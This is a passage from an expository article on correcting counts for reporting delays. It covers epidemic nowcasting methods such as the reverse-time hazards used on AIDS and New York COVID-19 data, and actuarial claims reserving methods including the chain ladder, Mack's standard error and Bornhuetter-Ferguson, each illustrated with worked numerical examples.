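Lawless's method, which divides the reports received by F(T − t), gives the same nowcasts as the Poisson likelihood, 100 and 90, with no assumption about how many events happen each day. It takes each row's total so far as given and models only how that total splits between delays. Day 4's 80 reports split between delays 0 and 1 with probabilities 0.5/0.8 and 0.3/0.8, which do not depend on the rate λ. A coach crash that doubles one day's admissions therefore does not distort the estimated delays, as long as the hospital processes the forms at its usual speed. Seaman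 and colleagues report a proof by Kalbfleisch and Lawless that the two methods must agree whenever the Poisson model has a free rate for every day.

However, the method ignores anything the analyst knows about the event rates, such as what an insurer knows from its exposure. Seaman and colleagues illustrate this with events that fall on day 0 or day 1 and are reported with a delay of 0 or 1 days. At the end of day 1, the records hold ten day 0 events with no delay, ten day 0 events with a delay of one day, and no day 1 events. From the even split of the day 0 events alone, the analyst would estimate the chance of a same-day report at one half. But if the analyst knows that events are equally likely on both days, there are probably many day 1 events still to be reported, and maximising the likelihood with that knowledge gives a same-day chance of one third.

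The name "reverse-time" comes from survival analysis. The standard Kaplan–Meier method estimates the chance of surviving to a given age by multiplying the chances of surviving each successive day. Running the clock backwards from the report turns right-truncated delays into left-truncated ones. Statisticians already had a version of Kaplan–Meier for left truncation, which arises when patients join a study after it has begun.

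Every F(d) below the maximum delay includes the factor for the longest delay, which can be estimated only from the oldest events. If only one day were old enough and it had four reports, one of which took two days, the estimate of g(2) would be 0.25 with a standard error of 0.22, and this error would carry into the nowcast for every recent day. Seaman and colleagues advise choosing a shorter maximum delay in such cases.

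### From AIDS to New York

Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric analysis of truncated survival-data, with application to AIDS*, studied the time from infection to AIDS among people infected by blood transfusions, not reporting delays. Nobody knew how many people had been infected this way, because infections were noticed only when people developed AIDS. By reversing time, they could estimate what they called the "identifiable aspects" of the distribution.

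Late diagnoses and late reports pose the same mathematical problem. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times*, applied reverse-time hazards to both and let the delays depend on other variables. In their continuous-time model, a variable multiplies the hazard g by a constant, which raises F to that power. If the shares reported at one hospital are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the shares at a hospital with an exponent of 2 are 0.25, 0.64 and 1.

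Harris (1987), in *Delay in Reporting Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, estimated that American physicians had diagnosed 42,670 AIDS cases by 31 March 1987, when the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) had reported 33,350. About 70 per cent of reports took two months or more, 23 per cent took seven months or more, and 5 per cent took over three years. With the missing cases included, the epidemic's doubling time had lengthened from about 6 months in 1982 to 15 or 16 months in 1986. *The analysis of delays in disease reporting* (1990) describes a regression for truncated delays that standard logistic regression software can run, because each g(d) is a simple proportion, such as 60 out of 300.

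Three decades later, *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays* (Harris, 2022) applied the AIDS method to COVID-19 cases in New York City. The health department published a daily file of case counts by date of diagnosis, but without report dates. Harris recovered the delays by subtracting each file from the next. The files for 21, 22 and 23 July 2020 listed 9, 65 and 132 cases diagnosed on 21 July, so the first three cells of the row for that date are 9, 56 and 67.

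On 26 September the file showed 456 cases for 21 September, almost equal to July's peak, and daily counts then fell steeply to 11 for the 26th. Harris estimated that 87.0 per cent of cases reached the file within five days and 4.1 per cent on the day itself. Dividing 456 by 0.870 gives 524 cases for 21 September, with a 95 per cent interval of 507 to 542. By 7 November the department had recorded 513 cases for that day. The variance formula λ(1−F)/F gives almost the same interval, so with thousands of cases the error in the estimated delays added little uncertainty.

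The nowcast for 26 September was much less certain. Each of the 11 reported cases represented about 24 cases, giving an estimate of 269 with an interval of 194 to 440. Even so, the corrected series showed cases still rising, apart from the usual weekend drop. New York's governor imposed restrictions on 6 October, and Harris argues that an estimate like this could have informed an earlier decision.

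### Beyond the longest observed delay

Suppose the office had started keeping records on day 4. It would have only three numbers, 50 and 30 for day 4 and 45 for day 5, and the longest delay it could have seen is one day. It can still calculate g(1) as 30/80 = 0.375, so 0.625 of the reports that arrive within one day arrive on the first evening. Dividing 45 by 0.625 gives 72, which is the number of day 5's admissions that will be on file within one day. The eventual count is higher, at 90.

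Neither more days of the same kind nor a better estimator would help, because the filled cells have means λp₀ and λp₁. Halving both probabilities and doubling every rate leaves these means, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. For day 5, a rate of 72 with delays (0.625, 0.375, 0), a rate of 90 with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a rate of 180 with (0.25, 0.15, 0.6) all imply 45 reports on the first evening and 27 on the next. The data identify the ratio F(0)/F(1) but not F(0) or F(1) separately.

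To estimate the eventual count from 72, the analyst has to assume something about the tail (the reports that take longer than any delay observed so far).

| Assumption about delays | F(1) | Eventual count for day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No report takes longer than one day | 1 | 72 |
| Delays follow a Poisson distribution | 0.88 | 82 |
| One report in five takes two days, as in the full triangle | 0.80 | 90 |
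| Each missing report has the same chance of arriving every day | 0.64 | 113 |

All four assumptions fit the two observed columns perfectly. Seaman and colleagues warn against being reassured by such a fit, because an analyst can check a curve only over the delays the records cover. If many events are old and nearly all their reports came in quickly, long delays are probably rare, but the distribution can still have a second hump at longer delays. They give the example of time to death from COVID-19, where a group of very ill patients might survive for a long time on ventilators.

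Verbelen and colleagues point out that the chain ladder method requires the delay probabilities to add up to 1 over the observed delays, which amounts to assuming that no claim is reported after a longer delay. Buchardt and colleagues prefer a parametric curve for the delays, because an insurer has to extrapolate beyond its records.

The CDC's adjustment of AIDS figures assumed that no report would take longer than 61 months. Cooley, Hamill and colleagues (1993), in *The assumption of no long reporting delays may result in underestimates*, estimated that 5.9 per cent would. The CDC's assumption lowered estimated AIDS incidence by 6.2 per cent in total. It also made the epidemic look flatter, as one would expect, because some of the very late reports for early years had already arrived, while recent years were missing all of theirs. Estimates of HIV infections worked back from AIDS cases could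 be 4 to 21 per cent too low.

### Choosing the maximum delay

A maximum delay that is too short leaves out late reports, while one that is too long makes the estimate depend on a few old events and on reporting habits that may have changed. Höhle and an der Heiden chose 15 days, although 11.9 per cent of their cases took longer to be reported. They did so because the median delay was five or six days, longer delays were hard to estimate reliably, and nobody managing the outbreak needed corrected counts from several weeks earlier. They included the slower cases in a final class of "15 days or more". This is a compromise, because some reports of events from exactly 15 days ago have not yet arrived.

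*Adjust a univariate time series of counts for observed but-not-yet-reported events*, a page in R Documentation, defines D as the "maximum possible or maximum relevant delay", and these two delays can be very different. One way to check a choice of D is to lengthen it and see whether the nowcasts change. Harris used 21 days for New York and found that a longer window made no significant difference. The instructions for a newer package, epinowcast's *baselinenowcast*, include exploring the data to find a suitable maximum. Even experienced teams can produce much worse nowcasts if they choose the wrong maximum, as the German Nowcast Hub's comparison of models later found.

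### How much history to use

Reporting habits change, so many analysts estimate the delays from a **moving window** of recent days. In the triangle, a window of days 3 to 5 gives g(2) = 17/80 and g(1) = 53/143. F(0) is then 0.496 and the nowcast for day 5 is 91. The estimate barely changes, but the standard error of F(0) rises from 5.2 to 8.7 per cent of F(0), mostly because g(2) now depends on day 3 alone.

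The R manual describes a second window shape, from Lawless's 1994 paper, that uses the same number of days for every delay. With three days each, g(2) comes from days 1 to 3 and g(1) from days 2 to 4, so the nowcast for day 5 is 88 and the error is 5.7 per cent. However, the data on long delays are older, which matters more when D is 15 days than when it is two.

An out-of-date window would have made Harris's New York estimate for 21 September much too high. Harris used cases from 15 August onwards and estimated 524 cases, close to the later count of 513. Between 21 June and 1 August, only 65.2 per cent of cases had reached the file within five days. Dividing the 456 cases then on file for 21 September by that share would have given 699.

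New York City's health department tested window lengths on its own records from spring 2020. Greene, McGough and colleagues (2021) explain in *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* that officials had used a three-week window and a Poisson distribution, guessing that three weeks would balance recency against stability. In hindsight, two weeks and a negative binomial distribution would have been better.

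| | Three weeks, Poisson | Two weeks, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (cases a day) | 544 | 306 |
| Share of days on which the 95% interval contained the later count | 16% | 81% |

Shortening the window reduced the errors more than using the negative binomial distribution did, but the distribution did more to widen the intervals to a realistic size. From August 2020 the department used a two-week window, or three weeks if more than a tenth of the latest week's reports had taken over 14 days.

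Splitting the data by place, like splitting them by time, leaves fewer cases for estimating each delay distribution. Greene and colleagues also nowcast each of the city's 177 postal areas. Using a single delay distribution for the whole city gave a mean absolute error of 2.9 cases per area, compared with 3.6 when each area had its own. Delays may well have differed between areas, but most areas had too few cases to measure the differences.

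### Delays grouped by report date

An analyst could avoid the empty corner of the triangle by taking all the reports that arrived today and measuring the delay of each. For the 92 reports of day 5, the shares at the three delays are (0.49, 0.33, 0.18). This is close to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but only because admissions were fairly steady. Charniga and colleagues call delays grouped by report date "backward" and delays grouped by occurrence date "forward".

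If events instead double every day, today's reports with a delay of one day come from a day with half as many events as today, and those with a delay of two days come from a day with a quarter as many. The expected numbers of reports are therefore proportional to 0.5, 0.3/2 and 0.2/4, or 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing by their sum, 0.7, gives shares of about (0.71, 0.21, 0.07), so the mean delay appears to be 0.36 days instead of the true 0.7. If events halve every day, the shares are (0.26, 0.32, 0.42) and the mean appears to be 1.16 days, although the office's speed is the same in all three situations.

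The raw column shares of a growing triangle have the same fault, however many days it covers, because every report date contributes the same distorted mixture. Dividing 45 first-evening reports by 0.71 gives 63 instead of 90. The reverse-time estimator avoids this fault because it compares each report only with others from the same admission day. If admissions run 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, the expected counts give g(2) = 140/700 = 0.2 and g(1) = 450/1,200 = 0.375, the same values as before.

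Another option is to correct the backward shares directly, by multiplying the share at delay d by 2 to the power d and rescaling. This requires the current growth rate, which has to be estimated from incomplete counts. Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping by occurrence date and correcting for truncation. They warn that correcting for both growth and truncation at once early in an outbreak overcorrects and makes delays look too long.

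The observation window, like growth, can distort delay estimates based on report dates. In the New York records for March to May 2020, the median delay was two days, but it was seven for cases that reached the department in June. The study covered only people diagnosed by 31 May, so all of its June reports were late ones.

### The total number of missing reports

Insurers often care less about any single day than about the total number of events still unreported. With a steady rate there is a short formula for it. Of the events that happened a days ago, the expected number still missing is λ times the probability that a delay exceeds a. Adding this up over a = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives λ times the sum of those probabilities. A delay of two days exceeds 0 and 1, so it counts twice in the sum, and a delay of three days counts three times. The sum is therefore the mean delay:

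expected unreported total = λ × mean delay

Suppose there are 100 admissions a day, with 50% reported the same day, 30% one day later and 20% two days later. The mean delay is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 days, so on an average evening 70 admissions are missing, 50 from today and 20 from yesterday. Under the Poisson model, the number missing also has a Poisson distribution, with a standard deviation of √70, or about 8. With Harris's mean delay of 3.31 days, a city with a steady 300 cases a day would always have about 990 diagnosed cases missing from its file.

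Because the formula depends on the mean delay, even rare long delays can add a lot to the backlog. If 5.9 per cent of AIDS reports take more than 61 months, they add at least 0.059 × 61 = 3.6 months' worth of cases. The formula also assumes that events occur at a steady rate. With 100 admissions today, the expected backlog is 60 if admissions have been doubling daily (50 yesterday) and 90 if they have been halving daily (200 yesterday).

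### Three targets

People who ask "how many admissions were there on day 5?" may want any of three counts. Estimating the eventual count requires an assumption about the tail of the delay distribution. The count within D includes only reports that arrive within the maximum delay D, so every day has the same time to accumulate reports. This count can be estimated from a reporting triangle. The count reported by a deadline includes all reports on record at a stated date, so older days have had longer to accumulate reports than recent ones.

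Suppose that one report in ten takes longer than two days, contrary to what the office believes. The expected counts are then:

| | On file at the end of day 5 | By the end of day 6 | Within two days | Eventual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 111 |
| Day 5 | 45 | 72 | 90 | 100 |

Many forecasting questions ask for the deadline count, for example how many deaths an agency's website will list on 1 March for a certain week. For a deadline S, the estimate is the number of reports received multiplied by F(S − t)/F(T − t). For day 5 as it will stand on the evening of day 6, this gives 45 × 0.8/0.5 = 72, so a forecaster who answered 90 would be 18 too high. This estimate is also less uncertain, with a standard error of 6.6 under the Poisson model with known delays, against 9.5 for the count within two days.

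Researchers who test a nowcast must also choose the date of the data they check it against. Harris estimated the number of cases reported within 21 days and compared it with the file of 7 November, which allowed 47 days for cases from 21 September to be reported. Greene and colleagues froze their data on 30 June 2020, which allowed 100 days for cases diagnosed on 22 March and 30 days for those diagnosed on 31 May. The choice of date makes a large difference when one in twenty reports takes three years, but little when nearly all arrive within two weeks.

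Estimating the deadline count requires the delay distribution only up to S − t. An office that opened its records on day 4 therefore has enough data to estimate the count for day 5 that will be on file on the evening of day 6, but it cannot estimate the eventual count without guessing at the tail of the delay distribution.

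## Insurance: claims that have occurred but are not yet reported

An insurer usually needs to know how many claims there will eventually be and what they will cost, because it has to pay every valid claim however late it arrives. It collects the premium before it knows what the policy will cost, and some of the cost appears only years after the policy expires. Bornhuetter and Ferguson (1972), in *The Actuary and IBNR*, quote a New York law that required every insurer to hold reserves for all losses incurred to date, "whether reported or unreported". Too small a reserve overstates the year's profit and may leave too little to pay the claims, while too large a reserve understates the profit, which the tax authorities dislike.

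### Unreported claims and claims that grow

OpenActTexts' *Loss Reserving*, a chapter of an online actuarial textbook, describes a claim's path from the accident to the report, then through one or more payments to settlement. At any moment, some claims are closed, some are reported but still open, and some have occurred but have not yet been reported. The insurer needs to hold money for the last two groups.

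A claims handler estimates the remaining cost of each open claim, and that estimate is often wrong. For example, a sore neck may turn out to need surgery. Actuaries call the expected growth in the cost of known claims **IBNER**, for "incurred but not enough reported", and the cost of claims nobody has reported yet **pure IBNR**. *Reserving in Two Steps* (Schlemmer and Tarkowski, 2013) defines total IBNR as the sum of the two. Bornhuetter and Ferguson saw no rational basis for reserving only for unreported claims, since the insurer is equally obliged to pay the extra cost of known ones.

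The same triangle can represent insurance claims, with accident years as rows and years of delay as columns. Year 5 then has 45 reported claims and an estimated 45 still to come. If handlers have estimated each reported claim at £1,000, and claims in this line of business end up costing £1,200 on average, the pure IBNR is 45 × £1,200 = £54,000, the IBNER is 45 × £200 = £9,000, and total IBNR is £63,000.

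Only the £54,000 depends on the delay distribution. A triangle of money combines the two amounts, which is a problem when they change for different reasons. Schlemmer and Tarkowski describe an insurer for which a new law on late reporting changed the pure IBNR, while a court ruling changed the cost of certain open claims. The actuary and the management disagreed about the open claims, and the standard methods could not help because they gave only a combined figure. Estimating the two parts separately took more work and data, but it was more accurate than the usual triangle methods on the sample data in *Reserving in Two Steps*.

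### The chain ladder

Actuaries work with running totals. This is the same triangle with each row added up from left to right:

| Accident year | By the end of the same year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 82 | 100 |
| 2 | 62 | 95 | 120 |
| 3 | 40 | 63 | 80 |
| 4 | 50 | 80 | |
| 5 | 45 | | |

The chain ladder method measures how much the totals grow from one column to the next. Years 1 to 4 have figures in both of the first two columns. Their combined total grew from 200 to 320, which gives a **development factor** of 320/200 = 1.6. The total for years 1 to 3 then grew from 240 to 300, a factor of 300/240 = 1.25. The estimate for year 4 is therefore 80 × 1.25 = 100. Year 5 needs both factors, so its estimate is 45 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 90.

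These are the same as the Poisson maximum likelihood estimates found earlier because each development factor corrects for one step of truncation. The reverse-time method estimated that 0.375 of the reports received within one year took exactly one year, so the other 0.625 came in the first year, and the development factor is 1/0.625 = 1.6. In the same way, the other factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25.

The method can be applied to claim amounts as well as claim counts. If late claims cost more than early ones, the money arrives more slowly than the claims, and factors calculated from amounts reflect that slower pace. Factors vary widely between lines of business. In OpenActTexts' example, the first factor is 1.49 and the ninth is 1.001. In the mortgage guarantee claims that the actuary Thomas Mack analysed, the first factor is 11.1.

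A triangle that mixes two lines gives misleading factors if one line is growing faster. Suppose a motor insurer's first-year claims are 90 per cent personal, with a factor of 1.25, and 10 per cent commercial, with a factor of 2. The combined factor is 1.33. If personal business grows by 5 per cent a year and commercial by 25 per cent, the right combined factor after five years is 1.41, and an average over past years will be too low. Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommend separate triangles for business that develops differently, but they also quote a fellow actuary's warning that a cake sliced too many ways leaves a "useless collection of crumbs", meaning that each triangle would contain too little data.

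### Mack's model and its standard error

For decades the chain ladder was a recipe with no probability model, so nobody could say how far off its answers might be. Mack (1993), in *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, worked out what the recipe takes for granted and found three assumptions:

1. Given a row's history, the expected next total is the current total multiplied by a factor f, which is the same for every accident year.
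2. The accident years are independent of one another.
3. The variance of the next total is the current total multiplied by a constant σ², which may differ between columns but not between rows.

He did not need to assume a Poisson distribution or any other, hence "distribution-free". The first two assumptions make the chain ladder estimate unbiased. The third gives its standard error. The squared standard error for one accident year is

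(estimated final total)² × sum over the remaining steps of [σ²/f² × (1/C + 1/S)]

where C is that row's own total at the start of the step, observed or estimated, and S is the sum of the totals in the rows used to estimate f. The part with 1/C is the **process variance**, the chance variation that would remain if the factors were known exactly. The part with 1/S is the **estimation error** in the factors.

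The constant σ² is estimated from the scatter of the rows' ratios around the common factor. In the triangle, the first-step ratios for years 1 to 4 are 1.71, 1.53, 1.58 and 1.60. Squaring each ratio's distance from the common factor of 1.6, weighting it by the row's first total and dividing the sum by three gives a σ² of 0.29. The same calculation for the second step gives 0.059. For year 5, the process variance is 24.7 and the estimation error is 5.9, so the standard error is √30.6, or about 5.5 claims. That is about half the 10.6 that the Poisson model gave for the same estimate of 90. The next subsection explains the difference.

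Mack applied the formula to a ten-year triangle that Taylor and Ashe had published in 1983. The chain ladder reserve was 18.7 million, with a standard error of 13 per cent. The standard errors for single accident years were larger, from 19 to 80 per cent. The highest was for the oldest year still open, where only 95,000 was left to pay, so even a small error was a large percentage of the reserve. Five other methods gave reserves between 16.7 and 22.3 million, and all but the highest were within about one standard error of the chain ladder reserve.

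His second example was the mortgage guarantee business, where claims in recent years had started much lower than in earlier years. The estimated reserve was 14.5 million, with a standard error of 26 per cent. The standard error for the latest year alone was 133 per cent. Only 13,121 in claims had been recorded for that year, and the chained factors multiplied this amount by more than 120. Three other methods gave total reserves between 17.1 and 22.0 million.

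Neither percentage allows for the possibility that the model is wrong. Mack notes that the standard error covers chance and estimation error, but not the possibility that the future will develop unlike the past. He adds that the second assumption usually fails when an insurer changes how it handles claims, because the change affects every open accident year in the same calendar year and the rows are no longer independent.

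### Which model lies behind the chain ladder?

Several other actuaries, also looking for a model, fitted a regression to the logarithms of the triangle's cells and called the result the chain ladder. Mack (1994), in *Which Stochastic Model is Underlying the Chain Ladder Method*, objected that it gave different answers from the chain ladder. He tested both on a triangle of American reinsurers' liability losses, in which one cell was -$103,000 because earlier estimates had proved too high. A negative number has no logarithm, so the analyst has to change that cell before fitting the regression. When the cell was replaced with 1, the regression gave a reserve of $191 million. With four other adjustments, two of which also dealt with an outlier, it gave between $70 million and $107 million. The chain ladder gave between $50 million and $53 million whichever adjustment he used.

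The Poisson model was a stronger rival because it reproduces the chain ladder's estimates. Renshaw and Verrall (1998), in *A Stochastic Model Underlying the Chain-Ladder Technique*, wrote it as a regression with one effect for each row and one for each column. They fitted it by quasi-likelihood, which uses only the relation between the mean and the variance and so allows negative cells. The variance can also be a multiple of the mean, which suits monetary amounts better than a pure Poisson distribution.

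Mack and Venter (2000) replied in *A Comparison of Stochastic Models that Reproduce Chainladder Reserve Estimates* that two models can produce the same estimate and still describe claims differently. In the Poisson model with a known rate, the number of reports received so far does not change the number still expected. In Mack's model the two numbers are proportional, so if half the claims are reported in the first year, 30 reports that year imply another 30 to come, and 60 imply another 60. Because the chain ladder also projects from the reports received, Mack and Venter concluded that only Mack's model should be called the model underlying it.

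Mack had already concluded from this difference that an actuary should use the chain ladder if a surprising total so far helps predict the claims still to come, and should otherwise consider the other kind of model. The total helps if a hard winter has caused more accidents, because late reports will rise along with early ones, but not if the early reports clustered by chance.

Year 2 had 62 reports in its first year and 58 later. Under Mack's model, the later count was high because the first-year count was high. Under the Poisson model, both counts were high because year 2 had a rate of about 120. An insurer cannot tell from one triangle which explanation is right, because each accident year occurs only once. To separate them, the insurer would have to know the rate from some other source, such as the number of policies in force.

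*An Investigation into Stochastic Claims Reserving Models and the Chain-Ladder Technique* (2000) took a more relaxed view and suggested several more models that give the same reserves. If many models give the same estimate, the choice between them mainly affects the estimated size of the error.

In *Mack's estimator motivated by large exposure asymptotics in a compound poisson setting*, Engler and Lindskog (2024) start from a standard insurance model in which the number of claims is Poisson and each claim has a random cost. This model breaks Mack's first and third assumptions, because the expected next total is the current total plus a fixed amount, and the variance of the next total does not depend on the current total. Yet as the number of policies grows, the model yields both the chain ladder estimate and Mack's error formula. An insurer with a large portfolio can therefore use the formula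 without believing the assumptions Mack derived it from.

For claim counts, σ² in Engler and Lindskog's model is f × (f − 1), which in the triangle is 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 for the first step and 1.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125 for the second. Putting those values into Mack's formula gives a process variance of 90 and an estimation error of 22, so the standard error for year 5 is √112, or 10.6, the same as the Poisson answer.

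The figure of 5.5 is smaller because the invented rows agree with one another more closely than Poisson counts usually do. Engler and Lindskog prove that the estimate of σ² remains noisy however many policies the insurer has, because the noise depends on the number of rows. With four rows, a Poisson portfolio would produce a first-step estimate as low as 0.29 about one time in six. An actuary with a short triangle should therefore compare the estimated σ² with the Poisson value before trusting a small standard error.

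Engler and Lindskog also simulated 100,000 triangles, with delays taken from the Taylor and Ashe data. For each, they compared Mack's squared error with the true expected squared error, both divided by the claims reported so far. For the three accident years they examined, the averages differed by less than 0.01, although the figures for individual triangles were spread differently. The result depends on two conditions that insurers often have reason to doubt. The number of claims must vary no more than a Poisson count, and the cost of a claim must not depend on how late it is.

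### Bornhuetter and Ferguson's method

The chain ladder relies entirely on the claims already reported, which is a weakness when there are few of them. Bornhuetter and Ferguson proposed using an expectation formed in advance. The insurer multiplies the premium by the share of it that it expects to pay out in claims, and reserves the part of that amount that should not have been reported yet:

estimate = reports so far + prior expectation × (1 − F)

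In their example, the 1971 accident year had a premium of $8.0 million after commission and an expected payout of 95 per cent, or $7.6 million. The development factor from the first report to the final cost was 1.650, so 1/1.650, or 60.6 per cent, of the cost should already have been reported and 39.4 per cent was still to come. The reserve was 0.394 × $7.6 million, or $2.994 million. The chain ladder would have multiplied the $4.25 million actually reported by 0.65, giving a reserve of $2.76 million.

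The difference matters most after an unusual claim. One unexpected $1 million claim in that first year would raise the chain ladder reserve by $650,000, because that method projects future claims in proportion to those already reported. It would not change the Bornhuetter-Ferguson reserve. The drawback is that the Bornhuetter-Ferguson reserve depends heavily on the expected payout. If an insurer cuts its prices by a tenth and forgets to raise the percentage of premiums it expects to pay out, its reserve will fall by a tenth, even though its customers are no safer. If the percentage is hard to judge, Bornhuetter and Ferguson advise choosing a high one.

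For year 5 of the triangle, suppose the insurer expected 110 claims before any reports came in. If half the reports are due in the first year, the method adds the 110 × 0.5 = 55 claims still expected to the 45 already reported, giving an estimate of 100.

If the insurer can say how sure it was of the 110, it can reach an estimate between 90 and 100. For example, it might give the rate a gamma distribution with shape 55 and rate parameter 0.5, which has a mean of 55/0.5 = 110 and a standard deviation of about 15. The earlier formula for a gamma-distributed rate then gives (55 + 45)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 100 as the expected number of claims in a year like this. Half of those are still to be reported, so the estimate is the 45 claims already reported plus 50, or 95.

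The three methods differ in how much the unreported claims depend on the reported ones:

| Reports so far for year 5 | Chain ladder: unreported | Bornhuetter-Ferguson: unreported | Gamma prior: unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 55 | 57.5 |
| 45 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 | 55 | 42.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 55 | 27.5 |

In the last row there are no reports, so the chain ladder multiplies zero by two and predicts that there will be no claims. None of the three answers is reliable in a line this large, because when 55 reports are due and none arrives, a failed data feed is far more likely than a safe year. All 110 expected claims may still be missing.

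In a small line of business, a first year with no reported claims is ordinary. If every number in the example were divided by fifty, the insurer would expect 2.2 claims, 1.1 of them reported in the first year. If that expectation is right, one year in three would have no reports. After such a year, the chain-ladder reserve is again zero, the Bornhuetter-Ferguson reserve covers 1.1 claims, and the reserve from the gamma prior covers 0.55. Reinsurers often see years like this because they pay only the part of a loss above a high threshold, and Bornhuetter and Ferguson had such business in mind.

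A vaguer prior moves the gamma estimate towards the chain ladder, and a firmer one moves it towards Bornhuetter-Ferguson. England, Verrall and Wüthrich (2010), in *Bayesian Overdispersed Poisson Model and the Bornhuetter-Ferguson Claims Reserving Method*, obtain both methods from the overdispersed Poisson model by choosing different priors. Actuaries reached such compromises without that theory, and Verrall traces the idea to Benktander in 1976. Benktander's version uses the Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate as the new expectation, which for year 5 gives 45 + 100 × 0.5 = 95, the same as the estimate from the gamma prior here.

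Alai, Merz and Wüthrich, in *Mean Square Error of Prediction in the Bornhuetter–Ferguson Claims Reserving Method*, say that insurers use these two methods more than any others because they are simple. They also note that nobody had derived a counterpart of Mack's error formula for Bornhuetter-Ferguson, and set out to derive one. A reserve that new reports barely change looks stable from year to year, and that stability is easy to mistake for accuracy. If the rate is exactly 110, the number of unreported claims has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of √55, or 7.4. With the gamma prior, the standard deviation is 8.7, because the prior allows for the rate not being 110.

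### Models of individual claims

A triangle leaves out most of what the insurer knows about each policyholder and each claim. Models of individual claims keep the dates, the type of claim and the customer's details. In Verbelen and colleagues' model of a liability portfolio, for example, the calendar and the amount of cover determined the expected number of claims.

Disability insurers need details about each person, because the cost depends on who falls ill and for how long. Buchardt and colleagues studied 416,483 people insured by a Danish company between January 2015 and September 2019. People often report a disability late, and the insurer then needs time to decide whether it qualifies for benefits. Recoveries show no reporting delay in these data, probably because the insurer itself ends the payments.

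Earlier models of repeated events assume that reporting delays are unrelated to the events. This is implausible for events in one person's history, so Buchardt and colleagues assume only that the insurer learns of each person's events in the order they happened. They first estimate the reporting delays, by fitting a curve to the reverse-time hazard, and the probability that the insurer will confirm a claim still under review. They then estimate how often people become disabled, correcting each period for missing reports and pending decisions.

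The corrections raised the estimated growth in the disability rate from about 10 per cent a year to about 36 per cent. The uncorrected estimate, which used every claim on file that the insurer had not rejected, was a trend of 0.098 a year on a logarithmic scale. The corrected trend was 0.304, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.188 to 0.357. Over four years, the rate rises by about half at the uncorrected trend and more than triples at the corrected one. The missing reports were concentrated in the latest years, so they hid most of the increase. An insurer that set its premiums by the uncorrected trend would have charged far too little.

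Buchardt and colleagues tested the method on 400 simulated portfolios of 1,500 people each. One parameter, which described how the risk changes after a first event, had a true value of −0.3. Their estimates missed it by 0.011 on average, compared with 0.157 when all the reports were used uncorrected and 0.148 when the latest year of data was dropped. A simpler version, which treats the events as a Poisson process, fitted most of the parameters in 7 seconds, compared with about 300 for the full method. The simpler version is nearly as accurate when events are rare, as disabilities are in the Danish data.

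### Checking a reserve

An insurer can start checking a reserve after one year, without waiting ten, because each estimate implies how many claims should be reported next year. For year 5 of the triangle, the chain ladder predicts 27 more reports in year 6 and 18 in year 7. If 33 arrive in year 6, the excess of six is within the standard error of 6.6 calculated earlier for that prediction, so one such year is not a reason to doubt the reserve.

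Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommended this comparison in 1972 and made it several times a year. For their 1971 accident year they expected $1.9 million of new cost during 1972. Without data on the timing, they suggested assuming that 40 per cent of that cost would appear by the end of March and 70 per cent by the end of June. When they studied their own figures, which covered only large losses, they were somewhat surprised to find that the older accident years were also busiest in the first quarter.

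When an old accident year costs more than expected, all the younger ones can too. In an example from Bornhuetter and Ferguson, an insurer growing by 30 per cent a year finds that one accident year cost $200,000 more than expected between its third and fourth annual reports. At the time of the next reserve, three younger accident years have yet to go through that stage. After adjusting for growth, the insurer should expect them to cost an extra $338,000, $439,000 and $571,000. The right reserve is $3.04 million, but a formula that looks back only one year, which many companies still used at the time, gives $1.95 million.

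In a **back-test**, the actuary deletes the most recent reports, makes the estimate again and compares it with the reports that arrived. At the end of year 4, the triangle would have given factors of 240/150 = 1.6 and 220/177 = 1.24. These would have predicted 15 further reports for year 3 and 30 for year 4, a total of 45, compared with the 47 that arrived. Verbelen and colleagues ran back-tests at a series of dates on their liability data.

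Back-tests need old versions of the records. Buchardt and colleagues recommend back-tests but could not run one, because their data showed the portfolio on a single valuation date. They also point out that testing a model on a random held-back part of the data, the usual substitute, does not work here because that part is missing late reports too. Even a long history provides fewer tests than it seems to, because a change in claims handling affects ten accident years at once, so ten misses in one calendar year may have one cause. OpenActTexts advises plotting the errors by calendar year as well as by accident year to look for such changes.

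Mack's standard error covers the uncertainty until the last claim is paid, whereas the European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive the losses of a single year with a probability of 99.5 per cent. For reserves, the loss is measured by the **claims development result**, which is the estimated final cost at the start of the year minus the estimate at the end of it. A negative result means the insurer has to add to its reserves.

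Suppose that in year 6 the insurer receives 33 reports for year 5 and the expected 20 for year 4. The first factor becomes 398/245 = 1.62, and the second stays at 1.25. Year 5 now has 78 claims on file and an estimate of 78 × 1.25 = 97.5, so its claims development result is 90 − 97.5 = −7.5. Of the 7.5 added claims, 6 are excess reports and 1.5 come from the chain ladder's assumption that a larger total will grow by a larger amount. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate, with its prior expectation of 110, stays at 78 + 110 × 0.2 = 100, because the 33 reports match the 110 × 0.3 = 33 expected for year 6.

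Merz and Wüthrich published a one-year counterpart of Mack's formula in 2008. It includes the chance variation in next year's reports and the revision those reports will cause in the factors. With the Poisson values of σ², it gives a standard error of 9.2 claims for year 5, compared with 10.6 for the full run-off. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the insurer needs capital for about 24 claims on top of the reserve, or 2.58 standard errors, to cover 99.5 per cent of outcomes. The one-year figure is close to the full one because most of year 5's missing reports will arrive within a year. Where claims take decades to be reported, as they do for some industrial diseases, one year of reports removes much less of the uncertainty, and the one-year figure can be small even though the insurer knows little about what it will finally owe.

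## Epidemiology: estimating the epidemic curve and the delays together

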